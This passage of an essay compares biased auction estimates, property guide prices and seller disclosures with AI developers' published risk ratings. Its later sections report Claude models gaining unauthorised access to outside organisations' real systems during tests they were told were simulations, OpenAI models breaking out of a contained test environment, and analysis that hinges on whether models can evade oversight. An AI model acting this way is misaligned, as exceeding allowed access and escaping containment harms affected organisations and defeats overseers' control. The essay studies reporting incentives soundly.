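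Most of the error remained unpredictable. The second network explained 6.7% of the variation in how far prices departed from estimates, and 5.3% when the estimate was not an input. Removing the auction house, location and month lowered the figure to 3.4%, and removing the artist's name as well halved it to 1.7%. So the house and the artist each helped predict the error. Explaining several per cent of the variation helps little in forecasting one painting's price, but it can matter a good deal to a consignor choosing between houses, or to a house that sells thousands of lots a year.

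### Whether a high estimate moves buyers

An inflated estimate can prevent a sale whether or not bidders believe it, because it tends to raise the reserve. It costs buyers money only if it makes them bid more. Estimates and prices rise together, but they would do so even if bidders never saw the estimates, because better paintings get both higher estimates and higher prices.

A change in the houses' practice offered a way round this. Before 1973 the main houses typically published no estimates, and from then on they gave a range for every lot. Mei and Moses treated the change as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can use to compare similar cases with and without it. They took paintings that had sold three times and grouped them by whether the second sale came before or after the change.

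| Paintings | Yearly return, first to second sale | Yearly return, second to third sale |
|---|---|---|
| 227 whose second sale came after the change | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| 256 whose second sale came before it | 6.8% | 10.1% |

Owners who bought a work without an estimate and sold it with one did well, while the people who bought from them did worse. Mei and Moses concluded that estimates had pushed prices up and that buyers had not fully allowed for the auction houses' interests.

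The comparison is rough because the two groups of paintings changed hands at different times, and overall art prices may have moved in between. After adjusting for the overall market, Mei and Moses still found a small effect, with paintings that had higher estimates at purchase doing worse afterwards. For Old Masters, where the effect was strongest, doubling the estimate went with a resale price about 2% lower over the whole period of ownership, which averaged 28 years across their data. Aubry and colleagues add that Mei and Moses did not account for how the market prices a painting's characteristics, so the higher estimates may only have reflected what bidders were already willing to pay.

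Gershkov and Toxvaerd objected, more basically, that honest estimates and fully rational bidders would produce the same pattern. The earlier example of two dealers and a painting of doubtful authenticity shows why. Suppose the house begins publishing its test between the first and second sales. The average price rises from $35,000 to $50,000 and stays there, so the first owner gains 43% and the second gains nothing. If publication begins between the second and third sales instead, the second owner gets the 43% gain and the first gets none. Without anyone being fooled, the example produces an exaggerated form of the returns that Mei and Moses found.

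Gershkov and Toxvaerd show that the direction of the price changes is not enough to determine whether buyers were rational in 1973. They do not show that buyers were rational, since their model assumes that the house tells the truth and that earlier buyers did not see the change coming. To show that buyers were credulous, a researcher would have to find that prices rose by more than rational bidding can explain. That is difficult because the rational increase depends on how much the house knows, and in the dealers' example it ranged from about $1,600 to $15,000.

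Mei and Moses also found that the share of lots that sold at Sotheby's in New York fell over the decades, which they took as a sign that buyers were refusing to pay inflated prices. But they also report that reserves had become much more common over the previous 50 years, until probably more than 95% of lots had one. That change would have lowered the sale rate even if buyers had learned nothing, because a lot without a reserve sells to anyone who bids.

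Another reason to think that estimates influence bids is anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to drift towards a number they have recently seen. According to Bruno and Nocera, Beggs and Graddy found anchoring in art auctions, where a painting's previous price seems to influence both its new low estimate and its next sale price. If bidders anchor on an old price, they may well anchor on a printed estimate too. But the finding also makes the effect of estimates harder to detect, because when the same old price influences both the specialist and the bidders, a high estimate and a high bid will appear together even if neither caused the other.

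Later resales provide the most direct test so far of whether buyers correct for aggressive estimates. If they do, an aggressive estimate should not affect their returns. Aubry and colleagues found 246 paintings that sold in 2015 and again between 2016 and 2018. For a given estimate and price, a painting that the network had valued 10% higher returned about half a percentage point more a year. Buyers therefore did slightly worse when the house had been more aggressive than the network, as expected if the estimate had influenced their bids. The result barely meets a lenient standard of statistical significance. People who resell a painting within three years are also unusual, so the finding may not apply to buyers in general.

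The same resales suggest that buyers can do worse by ignoring an estimate than by following it. A buyer who paid 10% more relative to the estimate earned nearly two percentage points less a year. The winner's curse probably explains part of this gap.

### When the house has money in the lot

Guarantees should make auction houses' motives easier to see, because a house that guarantees a price can lose money if the bidding falls short. Suppose a house has guaranteed a seller $10m for a painting, has not passed the risk to an outside backer, and expects the bidding to stop at $9m. At Christie's rates, another $1m of bidding would earn the house $150,000 in buyer's premium and save it the $1m shortfall it would otherwise have to pay the seller. Without the guarantee, it would gain only the $150,000, plus any share of the seller's commission. Houses should therefore shade their estimates most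 on the lots they have guaranteed, upwards if they believe that high estimates raise bids and downwards if they believe that low estimates attract competition.

The studies described here offer little evidence on how guarantees affect the bias in estimates. Mei and Moses mention that houses sometimes guarantee a minimum based on the low estimate, which gives sellers another reason to want a high estimate. Ekelund and colleagues describe guarantees as a way for houses to share risk with owners of the best works. Neither study compares guaranteed lots with the rest, and the data that Aubry and colleagues list do not include guarantees. The remaining evidence comes from single cases such as the Blaquier-Arrieta sale, where a guarantee did not keep the estimates down.

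Houses offer guarantees on the works they have competed hardest to win, so guaranteed lots might have higher estimates than ordinary lots because of that competition rather than the money at risk. A more informative comparison would be between lots the house guaranteed itself and lots where an outside backer took on the risk. Sellers of both kinds were important enough to receive a guarantee, but the house's exposure differs. This comparison could still be skewed, because outside backers may pick the safer works and leave the house with the rest.

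### What prices cannot show about motive

The best-supported finding is that errors in the auction houses' estimates are partly systematic, since Aubry and colleagues could predict some of them from information available before the sale. The direction of the bias varies across the market. Sotheby's overestimated cheap silver while Christie's underestimated it, and Italian paintings seemed to be overestimated in Italy and underestimated abroad.

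The motive is much harder to establish. Aubry and colleagues suspect a mixture of strategy and shared habits of mind. Differences between houses suggest to them that each follows its own strategy, while errors that persist for an artist at every house look more like a shared habit. Both readings are plausible, but each pattern could have the other cause. One house may employ more optimistic specialists than another, and all houses have the same reason to flatter the owners of an artist's work if those owners have large collections to sell.

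Auction houses' private estimates would be better evidence. Before guaranteeing a painting, a house presumably has to estimate privately what the painting will probably fetch. If the published range were regularly higher or lower than that private figure, the house would be shading its published estimates.

A consignor can adjust for a predictable error without knowing its cause. If a painting is by one of the artists whose work is most overestimated, and the estimate's midpoint is $100,000, the consignor might do better to plan on about $79,000. This adjustment is possible because thousands of earlier estimates can be compared with sale prices.

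## What made sellers' information more reliable in other auctions

A record of past errors lets readers correct an estimate after a seller publishes it, but some other auction markets have tried to improve the information beforehand. Laws on house advertising restrict the price a seller may publish, as did a former New York rule on art auctions. Car inspections and the professional grading of baseball cards give buyers another source of information without restricting what the seller says.

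These markets also differ in the kind of information involved. The guide price of a house is a forecast, like an art estimate or a risk rating. The dents in a car and the worn corners of a baseball card are facts an inspector can check today. Evidence about forecasts is more relevant to AI risk reports, but most of the measured improvements were in information about facts.

### Guide prices in Dublin

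In Dublin in the mid-2000s, estate agents had to publish a guide price three weeks before auctioning a house. The guide was not binding, and the seller's reserve stayed secret. Ryan and Brannigan (2022), in *Auction Competitive Dynamics and Guide (List) Prices in a Bubble Market*, studied 87 houses that sold at auction between September 2004 and February 2006, late in a long property boom. They compared each guide with the average price of similar houses, chosen with help from experienced auctioneers, and with the price estimated by a statistical model based on size, location and condition. The guides averaged 33% below the prices of similar houses and 24% below the model's estimates. All 87 guides were below the average for similar houses.

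The agents seem to have known this. At viewings of more than 700 properties, the researchers asked what price the agent expected, and the answer was always above the guide, usually by 20% to 30%. Agents may exaggerate to possible buyers, but both researchers had also just sold property of their own, and each time the auctioneer advised a guide well below the expected price. This suggests that agents in Dublin deliberately set guides low rather than making honest errors. Similar evidence about private beliefs is missing for art.

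Agents apparently hoped that a low guide would attract many bidders. An average of 3.2 people bid for each house, and Ryan and Brannigan found no sign that lower guides attracted more. But every guide in the sample was at least 25% below the price of similar houses, so Ryan and Brannigan could not measure how many bidders an accurate guide would have attracted.

Houses with guides 10% lower than those of similar houses sold for about 9% less, which the researchers attribute to anchoring. If they are right, the agents' low guides cost their own clients money. But there is a simpler explanation, which also applies to art estimates: guides and prices may both reflect qualities that the data leave out. Of two houses that look the same on paper, one might be worth €1.1m and the other €900,000 because of the light or the neighbours. An agent who takes 30% off every valuation will publish guides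 of €770,000 and €630,000, so the higher guide will go with the higher price even if no bidder has read either. The auctioneers removed houses with obvious peculiarities, but the researchers concede that an unobserved feature could still explain the pattern. The evidence that agents shaded their guides is therefore stronger than the evidence that bidders anchored on them.

Irish legislators responded with the Property Services Regulation Act 2011, which replaced the guide price with an "advised market value". The agent must now state the price they expect a knowledgeable and prudent buyer to pay, and may lose the right to practise for breaking the rule. Ryan and Brannigan did not test whether the published figures became more accurate. They suggest that the law might have pushed prices even higher had it applied during the boom, but that follows only if bidders anchored on the guide prices.

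### Australian laws against underquoting

Australians call this practice underquoting. New South Wales tightened its law in 2016. According to Propertybuyer, a buyers' agency, agents there must support their estimate with evidence, write it into their agreement with the seller and use the same price in their marketing. An advertised range can be no wider than 10%, and agents may not use phrases such as "offers over". Victoria followed in May 2017 with the same limit on ranges. According to the trade site Property Update, Victorian agents also may not quote less than the seller's reserve or less than a written offer the seller has rejected as too low.

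Nobody appears to have measured either law's effect by comparing guides with sale prices before and after it. In recent figures from Microburbs, a property-data company, 89,431 Australian auctions ended at a median of 8.4% above the guide, and the Victorian median was 10.3%. Microburbs concludes that the laws have not measurably changed behaviour, but without figures from before the laws, nobody can tell whether the gap used to be larger. The figures also leave out houses that failed to sell, which makes guides look too low, as it does for art.

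A small check by the consumer group Choice, *Real estate price underquoting*, avoids part of that problem because it also followed unsold houses. Only four properties sold within or below the quoted range, while 14 sold for up to 10% above it. Six others failed to sell at auction and went back on the market at more than the quoted price. Those six are the most suspicious because their sellers were apparently never willing to accept the quoted price.

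South Australia had already capped advertised ranges at 10% in August 2007. To assess that law, Kupke's *Renovating The System* set out to compare advertised and selling prices before and after the change, using more than 120,000 house sales in Adelaide. New South Wales and Victoria need a similar comparison. It should preferably include a state whose rules stayed the same, because selling prices also exceed guides by more when the market is rising.

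Victoria has since amended its rules twice, each time reducing agents' discretion. An agent who must justify an estimate with comparable sales can choose cheap ones, so the state tightened its guidance on which sales to use, as announced in Premier of Victoria's *Clearer Guidelines To Close Underquoting Loopholes* (2025). A ban on quoting below the reserve is also hard to enforce while the reserve is secret or the seller has not chosen one. Since 1 October 2026, agents have had to disclose the reserve seven days before an auction and publish the final price after the sale, according to Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Understanding property prices and underquoting for buyers*. They must give the reserve as a single dollar figure and update all their advertising to match it, according to Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Industry Q&As*.

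The new rule partly replaces a forecast with a fact, the reserve price the seller has chosen. A seller who sets a low reserve to attract bidders risks having to sell at that price. Buyers still can't tell from the reserve what the house will sell for, which may be far more.

It is too early to judge the results. Inspectors were enforcing the rule by late October (Crotty, 2026, *Victorian reserve price switch-up sees underquoting inspectors out in full force*). The number of auctions in Melbourne fell sharply as the rule began (Martin, 2026, *Melbourne auctions drop sharply as reserve disclosure rules start*). Some sellers may have switched to private sales to avoid disclosing a reserve, but the market was also weak, with auctions across the state capitals down almost 46% from a year earlier.

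### New York's limit on the reserve price

For about 30 years, New York City had a similar rule for art, which barred auction houses from setting a reserve above the low estimate. Rare Book Monthly explains that the rule was meant to stop houses from luring bidders with a price the seller would refuse.

Suppose a seller wants at least $80,000 for a drawing, and the house wants to advertise it at $50,000 to $70,000. Under the rule, the house had to raise the low estimate to $80,000 or persuade the seller to accept a $50,000 reserve, so using a misleadingly low estimate meant risking a sale at that price. But the rule didn't limit high estimates, and a house could comply by lowering the reserve instead of raising the estimate.

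The city abolished the rule in 2022, so a reserve may now exceed the low estimate (National Law Review, *New York City Lifts Rules Governing Auctions*, 2022). The Art Newspaper's *New York City removes rules governing auction houses* (2022) reports that the city also abolished auctioneers' licences and several disclosure requirements, and that it made these changes to stimulate the economy after the pandemic. City officials said they had received very few complaints and that general consumer law would be enough, according to Artnet News.

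The repeal could have served as a natural experiment, but at least one large house hardly changed its practice. Artdaily's *New York City eliminates the rules that govern art and other auctions* reported that Christie's and Phillips said they would act for the time being as if the rules still applied, while Sotheby's declined to comment. Christie's 2026 conditions of sale still contain the limit, with the one exception mentioned earlier. No before-and-after comparison of estimates seems to exist. Christie's may have kept the limit because bidders value it, or because the house prefers low reserves anyway.

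A rule like New York's works by tying the forecast to a commitment that becomes expensive if the forecast is misleading. An AI developer can usually rate a risk "low" without making any commitment that would be more burdensome if the risk were high.

### Inspecting used cars

The best measurement of how an added source of information affects auctions comes from the American wholesale car market, where dealers bid on each car for about 45 seconds. *Information Disclosure as a Matching Mechanism* (Tadelis and Zettelmeyer, 2015) describes an experiment on 8,098 cars that dealers sent to one auction site during 19 weeks of 2008. The researchers had technicians record damage to each car's body and interior, grade the car from 1 to 5 and estimate the cost of repairs. They then posted the reports online only for cars whose identification number ended in an even digit. The last digit has nothing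 to do with a car's condition, so apart from chance differences, the two groups differed only in whether their reports were posted.

For the first ten weeks the reports made no difference, and about 43% of cars sold in both groups. Most buyers probably didn't know the reports existed. The auction house then began emailing buyers every week about the reports. Over the next nine weeks, 45.5% of the cars with a posted report sold, compared with 39.2% of those without. The gap of 6.3 percentage points fell to 4.4 when Tadelis and Zettelmeyer controlled for the seller, the model and other characteristics. Prices did not rise significantly. *The Effect of Information on Auction Outcomes*, an early draft by Tadelis and Zettelmeyer (2010), gives average revenue per car offered as $3,888 with a report and $3,262 without. Controls reduced the difference from $626 to $439.

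The reports seem to have produced additional sales rather than just drawing buyers away from the cars without reports. The researchers compared those cars with cars from rental and leasing fleets, which were not part of the experiment. Sales of the fleet cars fell by seven percentage points over the same period, and the cars without reports did no worse.

Sales rose after both good and bad news. The researchers predicted each car's grade from its age and mileage and compared the prediction with the inspector's grade:

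| Condition, compared with similar cars | Sold without a posted report | Sold with a posted report |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than expected | 34.7% | 42.7% |
| About as expected | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| Better than expected | 43.3% | 53.7% |

Under the linkage principle, bad news about a car should lower the bids for it. Tadelis and Zettelmeyer attribute the departure from this prediction to differences among buyers. Some dealers specialise in rough, cheap cars and others in clean ones. Up to 12 auctions ran at once, and dealers could use the reports to choose which ones to attend.

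This mechanism is unlikely to help an AI developer that discloses bad news. A cheap car in poor condition suits some buyers, but hardly any customer wants a model with a higher risk of catastrophe. The reports added information about dents and repair costs, but the experiment measured sales, and nobody tested whether the sellers' own statements became more accurate. The inspection system was also not fully independent, since it belonged to the auction house, whose fees depend on whether a car sells and for how much. The ten weeks without any effect are still relevant to risk reports, because publishing a sound assessment achieves little if the people who need it don't know it exists.

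### Claims and descriptions on eBay

Without an inspection, buyers may have to rely on what the seller claims. *Price, Quality and Reputation* (Jin and Kato, 2006) measured how far such claims could mislead buyers of baseball cards. Collectors grade a card's condition out of 10, which online buyers cannot judge from a blurry picture. Jin and Kato tracked 1,124 eBay auctions of five well-known cards in 2001. Among cards without a professional grade, those that sellers rated 9 sold for 33% more than those they rated below 9, and those they rated 10 sold for 51% more than those below 9.

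Jin and Kato then paid for 107 ungraded cards, about half from sellers making the highest claims and half from sellers making moderate claims or none, and sent them to a professional grader. The genuine cards averaged a grade of 7.30 in the high-claim group and 7.37 in the other group. Eleven purchases never arrived or turned out to be counterfeit, and nine of those came from the high-claim group. Bold claims were therefore no guide to the quality of genuine cards, but they were a warning sign of fraud.

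Sellers could already have a card professionally graded for $6 to $20, whatever grade it received. The grader seals the card in a plastic case with a serial number that buyers can look up, so the seller's opinion no longer matters. Two-thirds of the cards in the eBay auctions had such a grade. In May 2001, a Ken Griffey Jr. card with a professional 10 typically sold for $1,450, while an ungraded one that the seller claimed was a 10 averaged about $94. Buyers as a group clearly doubted such claims, but not enough. The missing grade was strong evidence against the claim, because anyone who really owned a 10 could have multiplied its price by paying at most $20 for grading.

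Grading protected people who bought graded cards, but it did not make the sellers of ungraded cards honest. Buyers of ungraded cards tended to have less experience on eBay, and some evidently did not treat the missing grade as a warning. Voluntary review of AI risk estimates could similarly leave less careful readers unprotected.

Seller ratings solved only part of the problem. Highly rated sellers were less likely to commit fraud, but their genuine cards were no better than other sellers'. One seller completed seven sales to earn good feedback, waited until the details of those sales were no longer public, and then defrauded buyers in 25 of the next 27 auctions. Losing a good reputation did such a seller little harm, because anyone could abandon a ruined account and open a new one.

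Lewis (2011) argues in *Asymmetric Information, Adverse Selection and Online Disclosure* that a used-car listing on eBay protects the buyer by acting as a contract to deliver the car it describes. This protection matters because three-quarters of the cars go to buyers in another state, which might otherwise make deception easier. A material misstatement is fraud, eBay keeps a copy of the page for at least 20 days after the sale, and most buyers collect the car in person, often before paying. Sellers of good cars therefore have reason to describe them in detail, as in the earlier example of unravelling.

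Using more than 82,000 listings, Lewis found that a car with ten photographs sold for about 1.75% more than a comparable one with nine, or roughly $190 on an average car. Sellers may post more photographs of better cars, so Lewis also looked at dealers who switched to software that made photographs easier to post. They added about ten photographs per listing, and the link between photographs and price weakened but remained. This supports the view that photographs raise prices, provided that dealers did not switch just as their stock improved and that the software did not raise bids by making the page look more professional.

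A car buyer can compare the car with its photographs and has a legal remedy if they don't match. That is a better reason to trust the listings than higher prices, which do not prove that the descriptions were accurate. Lewis did not inspect the cars, and card buyers also paid more for claims that turned out to be worthless. A forecast is harder to enforce in this way, because a forecaster can be wrong without having said anything false. An AI developer that misreports a test result is like a seller who posts a picture of a different car. If the developer reports the result accurately but is too optimistic about what it implies, neither an inspection nor a contract of this kind will easily catch that optimism.

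### A forecast written for internal use

After a change in the law, Oklahoma began releasing its internal cost forecasts for highway projects to the contractors bidding on them. Tadelis and Zettelmeyer cite research by De Silva and colleagues, who found that average bids fell after the change. The lowest bid normally wins such a contract, so the state paid less, as the linkage principle predicts when applied to a buyer.

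The finding is about how bidders used the estimates, not whether the estimates were accurate. But contractors had some reason to believe the state's figures, at least when it first released them, because it had been preparing them for its own planning. Once officials know that contractors will read an estimate, they have a reason to set it low. A rule requiring AI developers to publish their internal risk estimates would have the same problem, since staff who expect publication may start to distort the internal figures too.

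## What AI developers report about risk and what they stand to gain

AI developers publish forecasts of the risk from their own models, mostly in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's are the most useful to study because the company has rated much the same risk five times since October 2025, so readers can see how the rating changed and what reasons the company gave. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework behind the reports, requires a new one every three to six months.

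### What the ratings measure

The February report covers four threat models, which are accounts of how AI could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that its models would help small groups obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk for new kinds of weapons, which could be far deadlier than COVID-19, "low" with substantial uncertainty. It gave a "very low" rating to the risk from automated research, which could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power. Anthropic concluded that its work to date passed a "societal cost-benefit test".

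The report assesses each risk in two ways. Marginal risk is the risk Anthropic's models add to that from other developers' models, and absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Marginal risk can fall without any improvement at Anthropic. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, an attacker can use that one, and Anthropic's model adds less risk.

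In the 186-page August report, Anthropic set out its reasoning about misalignment more formally. A blog post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains the method. Anthropic divides misalignment into types, according to whether anyone has already seen it and how widely it affects a model's behaviour. The risk from each type is

probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent,

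and the overall risk is the sum. But Anthropic fills in the formula with words such as "low" and "somewhat low", which makes it hard to see how far the factors depend on one another. Much of the argument rests on a single claim, that the models are unlikely to be able to evade oversight in secret.

A hypothetical example shows why that claim matters. If there is a 10% chance of dangerous misalignment and safeguards would miss 10% of the harm, the expected harm is 1% of a full catastrophe. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the models can evade oversight, in which case misalignment is 50% likely and safeguards would miss 90% of the harm. The expected harm rises to 5.4%, mostly from the case in which the claim is false. As Zvi notes, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

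The section on new kinds of weapons does contain numbers. By Zvi's account, Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Zvi quotes overall figures of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what the same ranges give for ten groups. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, which would not be clear from the word "low" alone. The numbers also make the forecast easier to dispute, because Zvi could object to particular steps, such as the chance of accidental release, which he argues looks far too small given the historical record.

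### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings for misalignment have changed as follows:

| Date | Rating |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Spring 2026, for Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026, for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Very low" |
| August 2026 | "Low" |

Bowman and colleagues gave the October rating, and Anthropic published the spring one in a separate report on a single model. The June rating comes from a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release. The card's summary originally gave the risk as "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match the main text. Seven weeks later, the company actually raised its rating from "very low" to "low". Because the scale has so few steps, a clerical error can look the same as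 a real change in a company's view of catastrophic risk.

What the rating covers also changed. February's rating covered what Anthropic called sabotage, which included innocent mistakes a model might make in a high-stakes situation. August's rating excludes honest mistakes, according to Zvi. A narrower definition should lower the rating if nothing else changes, so the rise probably understates how much Anthropic's concern grew.

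Anthropic attributed the rise to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In each case the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July and found the fourth in August. The fourth took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main model in the February report. It had already happened when Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low", but the company did not know about it.

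Even so, Anthropic wrote in August that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and that it had raised the rating to allow for uncertainty. Zvi finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, because Anthropic rates one component, the risk that somebody deliberately engineers misalignment, as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than the risk from one component.

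Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5, with access to internal messages and documents, check the draft for omissions. The Next Web reports that the model's review was largely favourable but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also disclosed that the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The published one-word rating does not show this disagreement, which would have been more informative to readers than the rating itself.

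### The missing weapons filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers, which block conversations about making biological weapons, did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, The Next Web reports, and they produced 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so the exchanges never reached Anthropic's normal review. The company acknowledged that in February it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and it raised that month's risk rating for weapons from "very low" to "low".

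To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the contractors had written. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random sample of 30 from red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk in practice.

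The check was least thorough where a malicious user would have been hardest to spot. Anthropic conceded that such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If 19 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in five. It is also unclear how many harmful transcripts the scan missed. Anthropic sensibly concluded that it probably has other gaps of this kind that it has not found.

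A developer can also keep its risk estimate the same and change the threshold the estimate has to stay below. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reports that its models may give significant help to such attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but Anthropic adopted it at about the time its models might have met the old threshold.

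### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI reports risk mainly through system cards, in which it assesses each new model under its Preparedness Framework. It rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, which is for models that can carry out advanced cyberattacks on their own. This rating is evidence that OpenAI does not always understate risk.

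In May 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control, meaning that an AI system escapes human direction. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, that OpenAI had not assigned these tiers for any of its three major releases since May. The group argues that the Preparedness Framework does not fill the gap because it does not assess loss of control. That danger was already topical because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained test environment.

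OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations. The reply explains why the company has two frameworks, but not why it left out the tiers. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI carried out the assessment and disliked the result, never carried it out, or thought it redundant. The complaint is an advocacy group's reading of the law and does not establish a violation.

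Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm, and the company reports whether its leading models have reached them. Google and OpenAI mostly rate what a model can do, whereas Anthropic also rates how much harm to expect with its safeguards in place. An outsider with access to the model can check a capability rating by repeating the tests. Anthropic's rating of expected harm is closer to what the public needs to know, but it depends much more on judgement.

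### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The Act defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risk from models they use internally, but the Act does not require them to give a probability.

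Developers choose most of the rules that SB 53 holds them to, as Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told *Fortune*. OpenAI faces a complaint about risk tiers only because it promised them. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which contain fewer promises they could breach, although it also stops them from quietly abandoning specific ones.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments made it similar to California's law, and both rely on frameworks that developers write for themselves. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

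The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the binding AI Act. The code names the same four dangers as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each, though they may do so in words. They send the full report to the EU's AI Office, and the public receives a summary at most. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. That forecast is unusual in this field because events could prove it wrong within a year or two.

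### Who gains from a low or a high rating

A low risk rating makes it easier for a developer to release a model, reassure customers and attract investors. The money at stake is large compared with the penalties. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1m per violation, while a 1% fall in the share price of a company worth $500bn would erase $5bn, or 5,000 times the maximum fine for one violation. An employee with $3m in company stock would lose $150,000 if a high risk rating lowered the share price by 5%.

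A company can also benefit from giving its model a high risk rating. When it warns of advanced cyberattacks, it tells customers how capable its product is. A high rating can strengthen the case for regulation that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. A compliance bill of $10m a year is 10 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $100m, but 0.02 per cent for one that earns $50bn. A warning also protects the company against blame, because a disaster looks worse for a company that had called the risk "very low".

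Together, these motives could make a middling rating the most profitable one, because it is low enough to justify a release and high enough to look responsible. Anthropic's move to "low" is consistent with this, but also with an honest response to the incidents. The timing doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic raised the rating three months before it went public, when reassurance would have been especially valuable, but also when a company might most want its warnings on record.

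A rating's value to a developer also depends on what happens after it is published. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels, whatever its rivals did. The 2026 policy separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly despite the higher rating. If a worse rating triggers no burdensome action, a developer has less reason to avoid it, but it also protects the public less.

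### Paying evaluators in cash

AI companies give staff much of their pay in shares, including the staff who judge whether a model is safe to release. Some people in AI safety have proposed paying these evaluators in cash. An evaluator who holds no shares would not lose money if their warning delayed a release.

The proposal would cost little. Suppose a company employs 50 evaluators at $900,000 a year each, two-thirds of it in shares. Replacing the shares with cash would cost $30m a year, but the company would keep the shares it would otherwise have given them.

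A more interesting objection is that an evaluator with shares gives a more convincing warning, because the warning is expensive for the person who gives it. An invented example shows what this argument gets right and what it leaves out. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous. Evaluators with shares hesitate to warn, and those paid in cash warn more freely:

| | Paid in shares | Paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
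| Warns when the model is dangerous | 50% | 90% |
| Warns when the model is safe | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 72% | 32% |
| Chance of danger after reassurance | 2.6% | 0.6% |

The warning from the evaluator with shares is more convincing, but that evaluator stays quiet about half of the dangerous models, so reassurance from the evaluator paid in cash is more reliable. Reliable reassurance probably matters more than convincing warnings, because developers' risk reports are mostly reassuring and a company can follow up a doubtful warning with further tests.

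Another objection is that paying evaluators separately could mark them as outsiders. Engineers and managers may take warnings more seriously from evaluators who are paid like everyone else and so seem part of the team. Defenders of the proposal reply that a company should decide on the evidence, whatever it thinks of the evaluator's loyalty. A well-run company would do so, but the objection is about companies that don't.

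It is also unclear who counts as an evaluator. Executives often make the final decision on a release, and they usually have far more money at stake than the staff who run the tests. Paying junior evaluators in cash would not change the executives' incentives. It also would not remove the evaluators' interest in keeping their jobs, or the wishful thinking that comes from working among people who believe in the product. The change is probably worth making because it is cheap and removes one clear conflict of interest, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes risk estimates more accurate.

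### Testing the ratings for bias

Every real change in Anthropic's misalignment rating has been upwards. The early ratings may have been too low, but the risk may also have risen, because the models became more capable over the same period. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main subject in February, and by August the report covered Mythos 5 and the still stronger Model 2. Similarly, an auction house can raise its estimate when a consignor sends a better painting.

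Revisions are more informative when they concern the same models at the same date. An honest forecaster should not be able to predict the direction and size of such revisions on average. For a rare disaster, an honest estimate will usually drift down a little while nothing happens and jump when something goes wrong, so steady upward corrections to past ratings would be suspicious. Anthropic has so far made one clear correction of this kind, to February's weapons rating, which is not enough to show a pattern. The correction followed the discovery of a gap that the company apparently had not known about.

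AI developers have a stake in the answer, but they also know things that outsiders don't. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI progress. Company leaders expected slightly too much. AI experts expected too little, and the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) missed by the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90bn by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100bn by July. Readers who believed the leaders' forecasts would have been more accurate than those who dismissed them as salesmanship.

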